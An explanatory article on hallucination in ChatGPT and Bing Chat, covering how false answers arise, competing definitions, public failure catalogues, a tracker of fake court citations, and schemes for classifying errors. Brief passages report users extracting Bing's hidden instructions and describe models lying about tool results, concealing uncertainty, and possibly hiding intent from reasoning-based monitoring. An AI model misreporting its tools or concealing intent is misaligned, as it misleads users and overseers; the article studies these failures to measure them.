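# Hallucination in Bing Chat and ChatGPT: how to catalogue and measure factual failures in deployed chatbots

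## What hallucination meant in ChatGPT and Bing Chat

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Examples include a wrong birthday for a real person and a profit figure that does not appear in the company report the chatbot was summarizing. Researchers already used the word for such errors before 2022, but most people learned it through ChatGPT and Bing Chat. OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Microsoft followed on February 7, 2023 with a new version of its search engine, Bing, whose chat mode people soon called Bing Chat.

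OpenAI and Microsoft both warned users from the start that their chatbots could give wrong answers, but neither warning included an error rate. OpenAI (2022) listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among ChatGPT's limitations. Microsoft told early testers in its *Bing preview experience guide* (2023) that Bing might still show inaccurate results and that they should use their best judgment.

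### How a language model writes an answer

Both chatbots ran on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. To write an answer, the program takes the user's question, along with any other text the product supplies, and computes a probability for each possible next word. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. If a true continuation and a false one have similar probabilities, the program can produce either, and both will read equally smoothly.

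The randomness was easy to see in ChatGPT's first weeks. In their post *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported that the same question, about the gender of the first US president, had produced correct answers, incorrect ones and odd refusals.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why a false continuation can be probable in terms of patterns in the training text. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows regular patterns. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so although the model can reproduce one that appears in thousands of documents, it has little to go on for one that appears once or never. It has mainly the general form of a sentence about a birthday, which any date fits.

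Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They report the test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a model generates false statements after its first stage of training. They relate this rate to a sorting task in which half the statements are true, half are random plausible falsehoods, and the model accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The model will generate false statements at a rate of at least about twice its error rate on this task, though two corrections weaken the bound. One is small when falsehoods far outnumber truths, as they do for birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong ones.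 The other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning roughly that they match how often things occur in the training text. The result holds even if every training document is accurate. In a simplified case, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This fits other research. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that do not exist, cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training text.

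The bound applies only to the first stage of training. Before release, developers put a model through a second stage, which could in principle teach it to say "I don't know." For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to adjust the model toward answers that people preferred. OpenAI gave three reasons why this had not cured the problem. This stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against. A model trained to be more cautious also declined questions that it could answer correctly. And trainers write confidently about facts they know, which can teach the model to write confidently about things it has no information on.

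Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades its models is another cause of hallucination. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is tuning it to guess. Hallucination is avoidable in principle, because a model can abstain whenever it is unsure, but a model that does so will look worse on most scoreboards.

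### Answers with and without search

At launch, ChatGPT could draw only on its training and what the user typed. Its model belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, so its training did not cover later events. Its answers did not link to sources that the user could check.

Bing Chat added a search step, which Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes. A component called the Orchestrator turned the user's question into one or more search queries and ran them through Bing's index of the web. The product then passed the results to a newer OpenAI model, which Microsoft later identified as GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received four things together:

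- the user's message
- the recent conversation
- a set of hidden instructions, which Microsoft called the metaprompt
- the top search results

The chatbot wrote its answer from these pages word by word, as before, and the product attached links to the pages it had used. Microsoft calls this method grounding. It let the chatbot answer questions about recent events and gave users sources to check.

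An answer produced this way can be wrong even if it summarizes the page faithfully, because the page itself may be outdated or mistaken. Pages also contradict one another. This was still a problem in May 2026, when Microsoft warned in a post titled *Evolving role of the index* that an AI system that silently picks between conflicting sources "may confidently assert the wrong thing."

Bing's answer may also depart from a page that is correct. Search results make some continuations more probable, but they do not force the model to copy the page. Microsoft acknowledged this on launch day in a list of questions and answers, quoted in Jamaica Observer's *New Microsoft Bing will sometimes misrepresent the info it finds* (2023). *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) documents an example from Microsoft's own demonstration, in which Bing summarized a financial report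 and gave the clothing company Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9% instead of 3.9%. By April 2023, Microsoft had early evaluations suggesting that such errors might be more common in calculations, financial information, exact dates and prices.

In both failures, the user sees a false sentence followed by a link. Someone has to open the linked page to tell which failure occurred.

### What counts as a hallucination

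Definitions of hallucination vary, which affects how many are counted. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models," so the test is whether a statement is true. In its documents on Bing, Microsoft instead calls a response ungrounded if it contains a statement that the search results, the conversation or Bing's own store of checked facts do not support.

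Academic surveys draw a related distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts what the user has supplied. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which can be answered from the question alone. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the invented birthdays did.

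A statement can pass Microsoft's test and fail OpenAI's, or the reverse. If a web page gives the wrong opening year for a museum and the chatbot repeats it accurately, the statement is grounded by Microsoft's definition but a hallucination by OpenAI's. If the chatbot gives the correct year but cites a page that never mentions it, the statement is ungrounded by Microsoft's definition but not a hallucination by OpenAI's. The broad definition, "false or unsupported," covers both cases, which is convenient for collecting examples. But anyone who reports a rate has to state whether they counted false statements or unsupported ones, because a chatbot could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

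The definition also requires the chatbot to present the false content as fact. In its launch post, OpenAI compared how ChatGPT and a sibling model, InstructGPT, responded when asked to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus came in 2015 and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to pretend. Both answers describe a visit that never took place, but only InstructGPT's is a hallucination, because ChatGPT's did not present the visit as fact. The definition excludes stories and poems that a user asks for, for the same reason.

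Some people object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a fault in a faculty that normally tracks reality. A language model does not have the perceptual experience of a person who hallucinates, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Kalai and colleagues accept the point, writing that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience," but they use the word throughout their paper, including in the title. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* interprets the paper as an attempt to debunk the metaphor. The objection seems right about the mechanism, but the word is now standard among researchers, companies and journalists, and avoiding it would make most of the literature hard to find.

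### A chatbot is more than its model

People often attribute errors to "GPT-4" that they saw in Bing Chat. A deployed chatbot includes the model, the hidden instructions, the search tools, the settings and the interface, and any of these can cause or prevent a false answer.

A conversation from Bing Chat's first week shows how hard it can be to separate them. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, a blog post about the early reports, reproduced the conversation, which a user had posted on Reddit. The user asked where the second Avatar film was showing, and Bing replied that it had not come out yet and would open in December 2022. Bing at first correctly gave the current date as February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022 and repeated that for the rest of the argument, at one point suggesting that the user's phone had a virus.

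By then several people had got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions. Willison noted that this text might itself be a hallucination, but that is unlikely because different people had obtained nearly the same document by different methods. According to the instructions, the model's internal knowledge ended at some point in 2021, and it was to rely on web searches for anything newer. It was also to add nothing of its own when the search results did not contain enough information. So the error may have come from the model's old training data or from an outdated page returned by the search, or the long argument may have made it worse, but the transcript alone does not show which.

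Both products also changed while people were using them. Microsoft changed Bing daily during the preview. About two weeks in, it reported that very long chats could confuse the model and make its answers less accurate. It had therefore capped the length of conversations, and it planned to send the model four times as much search material. OpenAI patched ChatGPT soon after release, when users posted racist and sexist outputs. OpenAI also observed that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when a user slightly rephrased the question.

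A finding about a chatbot therefore describes one configuration on one date. An error rate measured for GPT-4 without search does not apply to Bing Chat, and a failure seen in February 2023 may have been impossible to reproduce by April.

Neither product exists today in its original form. Microsoft (2023) announced on November 15, 2023 that Bing Chat would become Microsoft Copilot. Windows Central reported in *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* that in August 2026 the company began to merge this consumer chatbot with its office counterpart, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and retired some features, including the consumer version of its Deep Research tool. The work version no longer uses a single model. According to Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, it chooses a model for each task by default, but employees can instead pick one from OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. Two identical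 questions may go to different models, so a tester who does not note the setting cannot tell which model produced an error.

ChatGPT, which has kept its name, had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to LIMSWiki. OpenAI has replaced its underlying model many times. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, then its newest model, hallucinated significantly less than its predecessors but still hallucinated. ChatGPT can now also search the web, but it doesn't always do so. When Kalai and colleagues asked it in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it answered without searching and got both the title and the year wrong.

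Cataloguing failures and measuring their rate are separate jobs, and both need repeating because these products keep changing. A catalogue is a collection of recorded failures that shows which ones occur. For example, *Incident 477* in the AI Incident Database records that early testers saw Bing Chat make up facts in long conversations. The rate is how often failures occur, so if somebody checks 200 answers and finds a false claim in 12 of them, the rate is 6% of answers.

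## Collecting examples from users and the public

Several people started catalogues of chatbot failures in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users were already posting false answers on Twitter and Reddit, but nobody could easily search these posts or tell which were genuine. Someone who gathers such examples has to decide who may contribute, what each record must contain and how thoroughly to check it before publishing.

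### Catalogues from 2023

In January 2023, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis opened a public corpus of errors by ChatGPT and other language models. They wanted many contributors because no single scientist was likely to think of every test worth running. For example, ChatGPT could not reliably count to four, but they wrote that in three years of looking for weaknesses in such models, they had never thought to check whether the models could count.

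Anyone could submit an example through an online form. The form required the name of the model, a brief description of the error, either a screenshot or the text, and an email address, which the organizers wanted for verification and did not publish. Contributors could also add a type of error, a link and comments. A separate page showed all submissions in a public table. Marcus and Davis preferred to include too much rather than too little, and admitted that they did not find every example compelling. They left out correct answers, partly because people already posted conversations of all kinds on the site ShareGPT.

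The table had nearly 100 rows within five days. Although the form was open, Davis entered 24 of the first 30 rows, many copied from other people's posts. Many rows record failures other than hallucinations, such as botched riddles and dull advertising slogans. The form did not ask when the conversation took place, so many rows give only the date of submission.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the corpus, but other projects drew on it. In *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship*, Fox credits it with inspiring a form that collects errors from business uses of AI. Sean McGregor, who led the AI Incident Database, asked in the comments on Marcus's launch post whether his database could copy the examples, and someone replied that it could, on one condition.

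The AI researcher Ali Borji collected failures in a paper instead. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) sorts them into categories, with examples mainly from Twitter. Readers could not add to it directly, so it grew only when Borji revised it. The first version appeared on February 6, 2023, and the eighth and last on April 3. A paper is easier to cite than a spreadsheet that changes every day, but it goes out of date faster. Borji warned that some of the failures might not occur in newer versions of ChatGPT.

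A user named giuven95 created the archive chatgpt-failures on January 2, 2023, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It covers both ChatGPT and Bing Chat. According to SourcePulse's *chatgpt-failures*, an automatically generated profile, an entry typically contains a description, a transcript, the correct answer and a link to the original post. Including the correct answer is a good idea because readers can put the same question to a newer chatbot and immediately see whether it still fails. According to *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models*, a page on the software index ecosyste.ms, the archive was last updated on April 7, 2023, four days after Borji's final revision. Both collections therefore cover only the first few months of ChatGPT and the first two months of Bing Chat.

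The AI Incident Database, which has lasted longer, collects news reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems and groups reports of the same event under one number. Its entry on Bing Chat, Incident 477, is dated February 14, 2023 and links to six items: five press articles and the Microsoft blog post on long chats, which the editors marked as the company's response. The entry is a good guide to the coverage, but it does not list each false statement with evidence against it. An automatic classifier filed the incident under overreliance and unsafe use rather than under the scheme's misinformation category, so a reader who searched only that category would miss it.

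The AI Incident Database normally accepts an incident only if someone has reported it elsewhere. The exception is what it calls a variant, a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, which users can add without press coverage. The database was still active in September 2026, when its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured Incident 1697, about a police officer's misuse of license-plate readers. Because the database covers more than chatbots, anyone studying them has to filter out many unrelated incidents.

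Press coverage also determines what gets into two other current collections. The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically gathers and classifies incidents from news sources. Journalists at the publication Indicator choose examples by hand for lists such as *35 notable AI fails from 2025*. If a chatbot invents a birthday and only one user sees it, the error is unlikely to appear in either collection.

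### The tracker of court filings

The main catalogue of hallucinations that is still growing in 2026 covers documents from court cases. People ask a chatbot for earlier rulings that support their argument, the chatbot invents some, and they submit them to a judge. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, tracks these cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin began in April 2025, when he was discussing the limits of language models in law and noticed how little data on hallucinations existed.

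Charlotin's tracker held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, when *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) linked to it. It had about 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert. Charlotin finds cases through tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

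Charlotin's tracker, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has a stricter rule for inclusion than any of the 2023 catalogues. It includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

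Each record gives the case, court, date, type of party, AI tool, nature of the hallucination, outcome and any monetary penalty. The record for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first made the problem widely known, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. It lists the tool as ChatGPT and the penalty as $5,000.

Court filings are easier to catalogue than private chats. A filing is dated and has a named author, and in many countries the public can read it. The opposing side has a strong reason to check the citations, and the check is often simple, because a cited case should appear in the court's records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. If a judge rules that a case doesn't exist, the cataloguer can rely on that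 ruling.

In a private chat, the user may be the only person who sees a chatbot's answer. They may not notice that it is false, and if they do, they may not want to publish the rest of the conversation. Some users complain in public app-store reviews about invented answers, but a short review seldom includes the question, the answer and proof that the answer is wrong.

Court documents contain little information about the chatbot involved. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the tracker's records on October 12, 2026 and counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. In 466 of them, the AI tool field contains only "Implied" or "Unidentified." Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about half mention ChatGPT or a GPT model. The tracker therefore provides good evidence that invented citations reach courts, but little about which products generate them. The named cases don't show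 that ChatGPT is worse than its competitors, since it is also one of the most widely used chatbots.

By Vaquill's count, 885 of the tracker's 1,492 US entries involve people who represented themselves. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 list a professional sanction and 158 list a monetary amount above $1, so fewer than half list either. These counts differ from Willison's description of the tracker as a list of lawyers who had been caught and usually disciplined.

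Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful. But the latest figures will probably rise, because some decisions reach the tracker months late. The tracker held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, but subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, so more than 200 older decisions must have been added since.

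Coverage also differs between countries. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. A large US total could therefore reflect open records as well as more frequent errors.

Two British lists show how much the inclusion rule matters. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker for the United Kingdom that reached 100 entries in October 2026. It includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau searched published judgments for undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. In one of its cases, a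 police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into the most tear-jerking statement possible, which would count as improper AI use even if every sentence in the statement were true.

Charlotin also lets anyone download and reuse his data, so others can ask questions he did not plan for. Pfefferkorn used it in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to study which lawyers submit such filings.

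### What a record should contain

A good record lets a stranger understand the failure, check it and try to repeat it. It needs eight fields:

- the full conversation, as text, with a screenshot or a link if possible
- the date of the conversation
- the product and mode, including any model that the user selected
- whether search was on, and which pages the answer linked to
- the exact false claim, in the chatbot's words
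- evidence that the claim is false
- attempts to reproduce it
- any harm that followed

Each record should cover one claim. If an answer contains four false statements and the contributor writes only "this answer is wrong", readers have to guess which statements the contributor meant, and someone who disputes one of them has no clear way to say so. Records from the same conversation can share a transcript.

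Evidence of an error has to come from a source other than the chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, when the opposing side and the court questioned the lawyers' citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the rulings, but ChatGPT had written those too. Better sources are a court database, an official document or the web page that the chatbot was supposedly summarizing. The contributor should save a copy of the source, because web pages change.

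To reproduce a failure, the contributor should paste the same question into several new chats and note the date and how often the failure recurs, for example "3 of 10 attempts on March 4." Asking again in the original chat is a weaker test because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues.

The harm field has separate entries for "none" and "unknown". The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warns that fake citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and can damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on invented opinions.

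For example, Janelle Shane, who writes *AI Weirdness*, a blog about the odd output of neural networks, tested Bing Chat by asking about her own posts. They were a good subject because she knew the right answers and anyone else could look them up. When she asked for more of the paint colors that AI had named on her blog, Bing listed ten. Four had never appeared there, and most of the descriptions of the colors were wrong. When she objected to one of the four, "Dull Lavender," Bing apologized, then made up a story about which neural network had produced it.

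Bing also mentioned a post she had never written, about the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. The table gives a record for one false claim from that exchange.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Partial. Shane shows her challenge and Bing's replies, but not the answer in which Bing first mentioned the post. |
| Date | Unknown. Shane calls the chat tab new, which suggests early 2023. |
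| Product and mode | Bing's chat tab; settings unknown. |
| Search | On. The screen shows a search for "Battlestar Galactica AI Weirdness." |
| False claim | "She used GPT-3 to generate an episode summary of Battlestar Galactica" |
| Evidence | Shane says that neither the post nor the separate newsletter that Bing named as its source exists. Bing's link leads to her post about Galactica, a language model from Meta. |
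| Reproduction | None reported in a new chat. In the same chat, Bing produced a long "excerpt" from the summary on request. |
| Harm | None reported. |

The record is convincing evidence that Bing stated something false and attached a real link to it. The linked page was about something else named Galactica, and the model may have made the error by combining that search result with what it had learned about the series. But the record doesn't show which version of Bing failed or how often it would have failed again. Shane wrote that the examples were not cherry-picked and that she did not think she had received a single response without a made-up fact, so the error was probably not a rare accident, at least for questions about her blog.

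### What can go wrong

Screenshots often begin partway through a conversation. In the Marcus and Davis corpus, one contributor noted that an example continued the session from their previous submission, so anyone who opens only the later row misses the start of the conversation. The missing part can change what the answer means, for instance if the user had told the chatbot to play a character or to answer incorrectly. A first visible message that refers to something not on the screen suggests that earlier messages were cropped. The cataloguer should ask for the rest and mark the record as partial if it never arrives. It's also worth asking about saved standing instructions, which some chatbots follow without showing them in the conversation.

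Anyone can fake a screenshot in about a minute by using a web browser's developer tools to change the text on a page before capturing it. The result can look exactly like the real interface, so studying the image will catch only careless fakes, such as one with a button that the product did not have on the stated date. A link that opens the conversation on the company's own website is much better evidence, though the user can delete it later. Marcus and Davis required an email address, as Fox's form also does, which gives the organizers someone to question but does not prove that the conversation took place.

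Some prompts are likely to produce made-up answers because they contain a false premise. One user asked ChatGPT for a scientific explanation of why genes code for different types of stars, and it gave one that cited nonexistent papers. This is still a hallucination, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles ordinary questions, so the record should note the false premise.

An example does not belong in the catalogue if the user asked for a story. Even the court tracker has a doubtful case of this kind, which it lists as a fabricated exhibit. In 2023, a Brazilian lawyer submitted a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT to the country's electoral court, which fined the lawyer.

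The example about genes and stars also appears twice in the corpus. Davis entered it from a tweet, and about four hours later the author of the tweet submitted it himself. Because the corpus, Borji's paper and chatgpt-failures all took examples from social media, anyone who merges them should expect more overlaps. They can find many by comparing source links and others by comparing the text of the false claims. Lee cautions that even the 100 entries in the UK tracker are not necessarily 100 separate judgments.

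If two users independently get the same false answer, the second report is evidence that the failure recurs. It should stay in the catalogue with a link to the first, much as the AI Incident Database treats variants. Catalogues can also contain clerical errors. In the Marcus and Davis table, a row about the price of a chocolate bar has the screenshot and link from a row about an invented biological theory.

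Many old prompts no longer produce the failures that users reported. According to one row in the corpus, ChatGPT had described a good scientist as white and male, but OpenAI had since changed the chatbot and it no longer did so. A later correct answer is not enough reason to delete a record or suspect the contributor of faking it, because the chatbot may have been updated and its answers vary randomly. The cataloguer should keep the record and add the new result with its date. A report is more doubtful if several people try the prompt on the day it is made and none of them can reproduce the answer, although a real but rare failure would also be hard to reproduce.

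Conversations with chatbots can contain names, health problems and details about an employer, and publishing a full transcript exposes them. Corrections can also reveal private facts. One person, correcting ChatGPT's false biography of him, gave his age, home city and a medical condition in the public corpus. A catalogue can avoid most of this exposure by keeping the full transcript private and publishing only the part readers need to judge the claim. Its maintainers should also ask for permission before publishing anything. Fox's form includes a statement that contributors agree to let their examples be used for scientific analysis.

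False statements about other people need particular care, because a catalogue that prints an invented accusation next to a real name spreads it further. Lee generally removes personal names from the passages he quotes, even though they come from public judgments. Replacing a name with a role, such as "a local politician," usually leaves enough to understand the error, but outsiders can't check the claim. Someone therefore has to keep the original and be willing to show it to researchers who ask.

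## Sorting the examples into types

Once a catalogue holds a few hundred records, readers need a way to find similar ones. That requires a classification, which is a set of labels with rules for assigning them. With a good classification, two people who read the same record will usually choose the same label.

The designer should first pick one question for the labels to answer. Each label then needs a definition, a clear example and a borderline case with a decision on whether the label applies. Exactly one label should fit each record, so the list usually needs an "other" label for unusual errors and a "cannot tell" label for incomplete records. The people who assign the labels are called coders.

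### Four ways to classify a failure

Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* sorts failures by the task ChatGPT got wrong. Its eleven categories are reasoning, logic, math and arithmetic, factual errors, bias and discrimination, wit and humor, coding, syntax and spelling, self-awareness, ethics and morality, and "other failures," which include being too formal or too wordy. Borji admitted to choosing the categories arbitrarily and noted that one failure could fit several.

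ChatGPT stated that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, then gave densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. Borji filed this under logic, presumably because the answer contradicts itself, but it is also a factual error. He filed the claim that 103 is divisible by 3 under math, and the claim that there is an "o" in "strengths" under syntax and spelling. All three are hallucinations, but anyone who looked only at the factual errors category would miss them. Task categories are more useful to a developer deciding whether to work on arithmetic or coding.

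*Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* instead sorts errors by how a claim relates to its source. It identifies three types in Microsoft's launch demonstration of Bing Chat:

- claims that conflict with the source
- claims that do not appear in the source
- claims that have no source and disagree with several websites

The first two are close to the academic terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic." Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe extrinsic hallucinations as output that nobody can verify from the supplied source or from outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues' definition instead requires a contradiction. A catalogue that uses "extrinsic" should state which definition it follows.

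An annotator who has the cited page can apply the Bing scheme without knowing how the chatbot works. But the scheme has no category for a claim that accurately repeats an error on that page.

A third approach sorts errors by what the answer contradicts. An input-conflicting error departs from the user's instructions or from material the user supplied, such as a text to summarize. A context-conflicting error is inconsistent with the conversation, and a fact-conflicting error contradicts established knowledge. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses these labels for AuthenHallu, a collection of real chatbot conversations that people checked by hand.

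Researchers define context-conflicting errors differently. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines them as contradictions of information that the user provided. *OnionEval* (2025) defines them as inconsistencies within the model's own output. *Drowzee* (2024) gives the example of a model that mixes up two people during a conversation. If a user mentions a flight on Tuesday and the chatbot later plans around a flight on Wednesday, the error is context-conflicting under the *Metamorphic Relations* definition but probably input-conflicting under *OnionEval*'s.

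The published examples from AuthenHallu show further overlaps between types. One user asked whether an object falling from 100 meters hits the ground with the same energy an object gains when lifted to that height. The model answered no, although it gave the same formula for both. The annotators labeled this answer fact-conflicting because the two energies are equal. But the answer also contradicts itself, and they labeled another answer, an algebra solution, context-conflicting because its equations were inconsistent.

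Another user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead. The annotators labeled this input-conflicting. The response ignores the question, but if the description is accurate, it would not belong in a catalogue of hallucinations.

OpenAI's categories depend on what the model did before it answered. Many current models first write out their reasoning, and may use tools such as a search engine, before they write the text that the user sees. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 categories of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment. Of the remaining nine, these are the most relevant to hallucination:

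- **Fabricated Facts:** the model presents information as true although its reasoning indicates that it is not.
- **Conceals Uncertainty:** the model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete.
- **Lying About Tools:** the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for someone. If its reasoning includes "I don't know, so I'll pick a plausible date," the error belongs under Fabricated Facts. If the reasoning includes "probably March, but I'm not sure," and the chatbot states the date without that doubt, the error belongs under Conceals Uncertainty. If the chatbot says it looked the date up but did no search, the error belongs under Lying About Tools. If the reasoning shows no doubt and the chatbot mentions no tool, the date is still a hallucination but fits none of the three types, so Fabricated Facts is much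 narrower than its name suggests.

An outsider usually can't tell these cases apart. OpenAI does not publish its models' raw reasoning, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is a barrier for outside auditors. Their own grader, another OpenAI model, received the full reasoning when it labeled categories like Fabricated Facts. A user may be able to spot an invented search, but only if the interface lists every search. The main exception is an open model, whose reasoning an outsider can read by running it.

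Williams and colleagues also tried grading without the reasoning, using prompts from a public collection of chats. Their estimates of how often these categories occurred were off by a factor of 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5 when the grader had the reasoning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Outsiders may therefore be able to estimate roughly how common such behavior is. But a catalogue needs correct individual labels, and a total can be about right even if many of those labels are wrong.

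Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't settle every case either. Williams and colleagues warn that the method relies on models revealing their intent in what they write, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

The table applies the four schemes to Bing's wrong figure of 5.9% for Gap's adjusted operating margin.

| Scheme | Question | What the coder needs | Label for the 5.9% figure |
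|---|---|---|---|
| Borji | Which task failed? | The conversation and the correct answer | Factual errors, or possibly math |
| Bing demonstration | How does the claim relate to its source? | The source | Conflicts with the source |
| AuthenHallu | What does the answer contradict? | The conversation, supplied documents and outside facts | Input-conflicting or fact-conflicting |
| OpenAI | What do the reasoning and tool record show? | The reasoning and tool record | Cannot tell |

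### The Bing launch demonstration, claim by claim

Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, published the original analysis of the demonstration in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on dkb.blog. Microsoft told Vice that it had analyzed Brereton's findings and that the demonstration had used a preview version (*Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem*, 2023). Brereton and the 2023 paper caught many real errors, but checking each claim separately shows that both also made mistakes.

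In the best-known error, Bing answered a question about popular pet vacuums by listing limited suction, a "short cord length of 16 feet" and enough noise to scare pets as drawbacks of the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum. Bing cited an article from the home-improvement channel HGTV, but Brereton found that the article mentioned none of these drawbacks and described a cordless vacuum.

Brereton later added a note that another version with the same name does have a cord. P.C. Richard's product page, *Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Bagless Handheld Vacuum*, lists a corded model with a cord of exactly 16 feet. Bing probably confused the two products, as Brereton suggests, rather than making up a number, but the claim is still false for the vacuum it cited.

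In the Bing scheme, the claim about the cord conflicts with the source if the HGTV article describes the vacuum as cordless, and is absent from the source if the article does not mention how the vacuum gets its power. The claims about suction and noise are absent from the source. The paper does not discuss the vacuum.

The correction did not reach everyone who had repeated the error. Willison added an apology to Bing after learning about the corded model, but the copy of the Vice article in the AI Incident Database still describes the vacuum as cordless, without a correction. Brereton's post, with the note, is in the same database under a different incident number.

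Bing's summary of Gap's results for the third quarter of fiscal 2022 is easier to check because everything in it should come from one document. The table compares the summary with the release from Gap Inc. (2022). "Reported" figures include one-off items such as write-downs, and "adjusted" figures leave them out. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Bing's claim | Gap's release | Result |
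|---|---|---|
| Net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2%; comparable sales up 1% | The same figures | Correct |
| Adjusted gross margin of 37.4% | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted | Conflicts with source |
| Merchandise margin down 370 basis points | Down 480 reported, 370 adjusted | Matches the adjusted figure |
| Adjusted operating margin of 5.9% | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted | Conflicts with source |
| Adjusted earnings of $0.42 per share | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted | Conflicts with source |
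| Full-year sales growth in the low double digits | No full-year sales forecast | Absent from source |
| Full-year operating margin of about 7% | No forecast | Absent from source |
| Full-year earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share | No forecast | Absent from source |

*Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* overstates the errors in the summary when it describes all the key figures as inaccurate. The sales figures in the first row are correct, as Brereton noted. However, Brereton mixed up the adjusted and unadjusted declines in merchandise margin, giving 480 as the adjusted decline and counting Bing's 370 as an error. At worst, Bing did not make clear that 370 was the adjusted figure.

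Brereton and the paper made the same mistake about sales growth. Both contrasted Bing's claim about the full year with Gap's warning that fourth-quarter sales could fall by mid-single digits. The release doesn't support Bing's figure, but the sentence they quote doesn't directly contradict it.

The boundary between "conflicts" and "absent" also needs a written rule. The summary's operating margin of 5.9% appears nowhere in the release, so one coder might call it absent. Another might call it a conflict because the release gives a different margin. A sensible rule is to choose "conflicts" whenever the source gives another value for the same quantity, and "absent" only when it gives no value.

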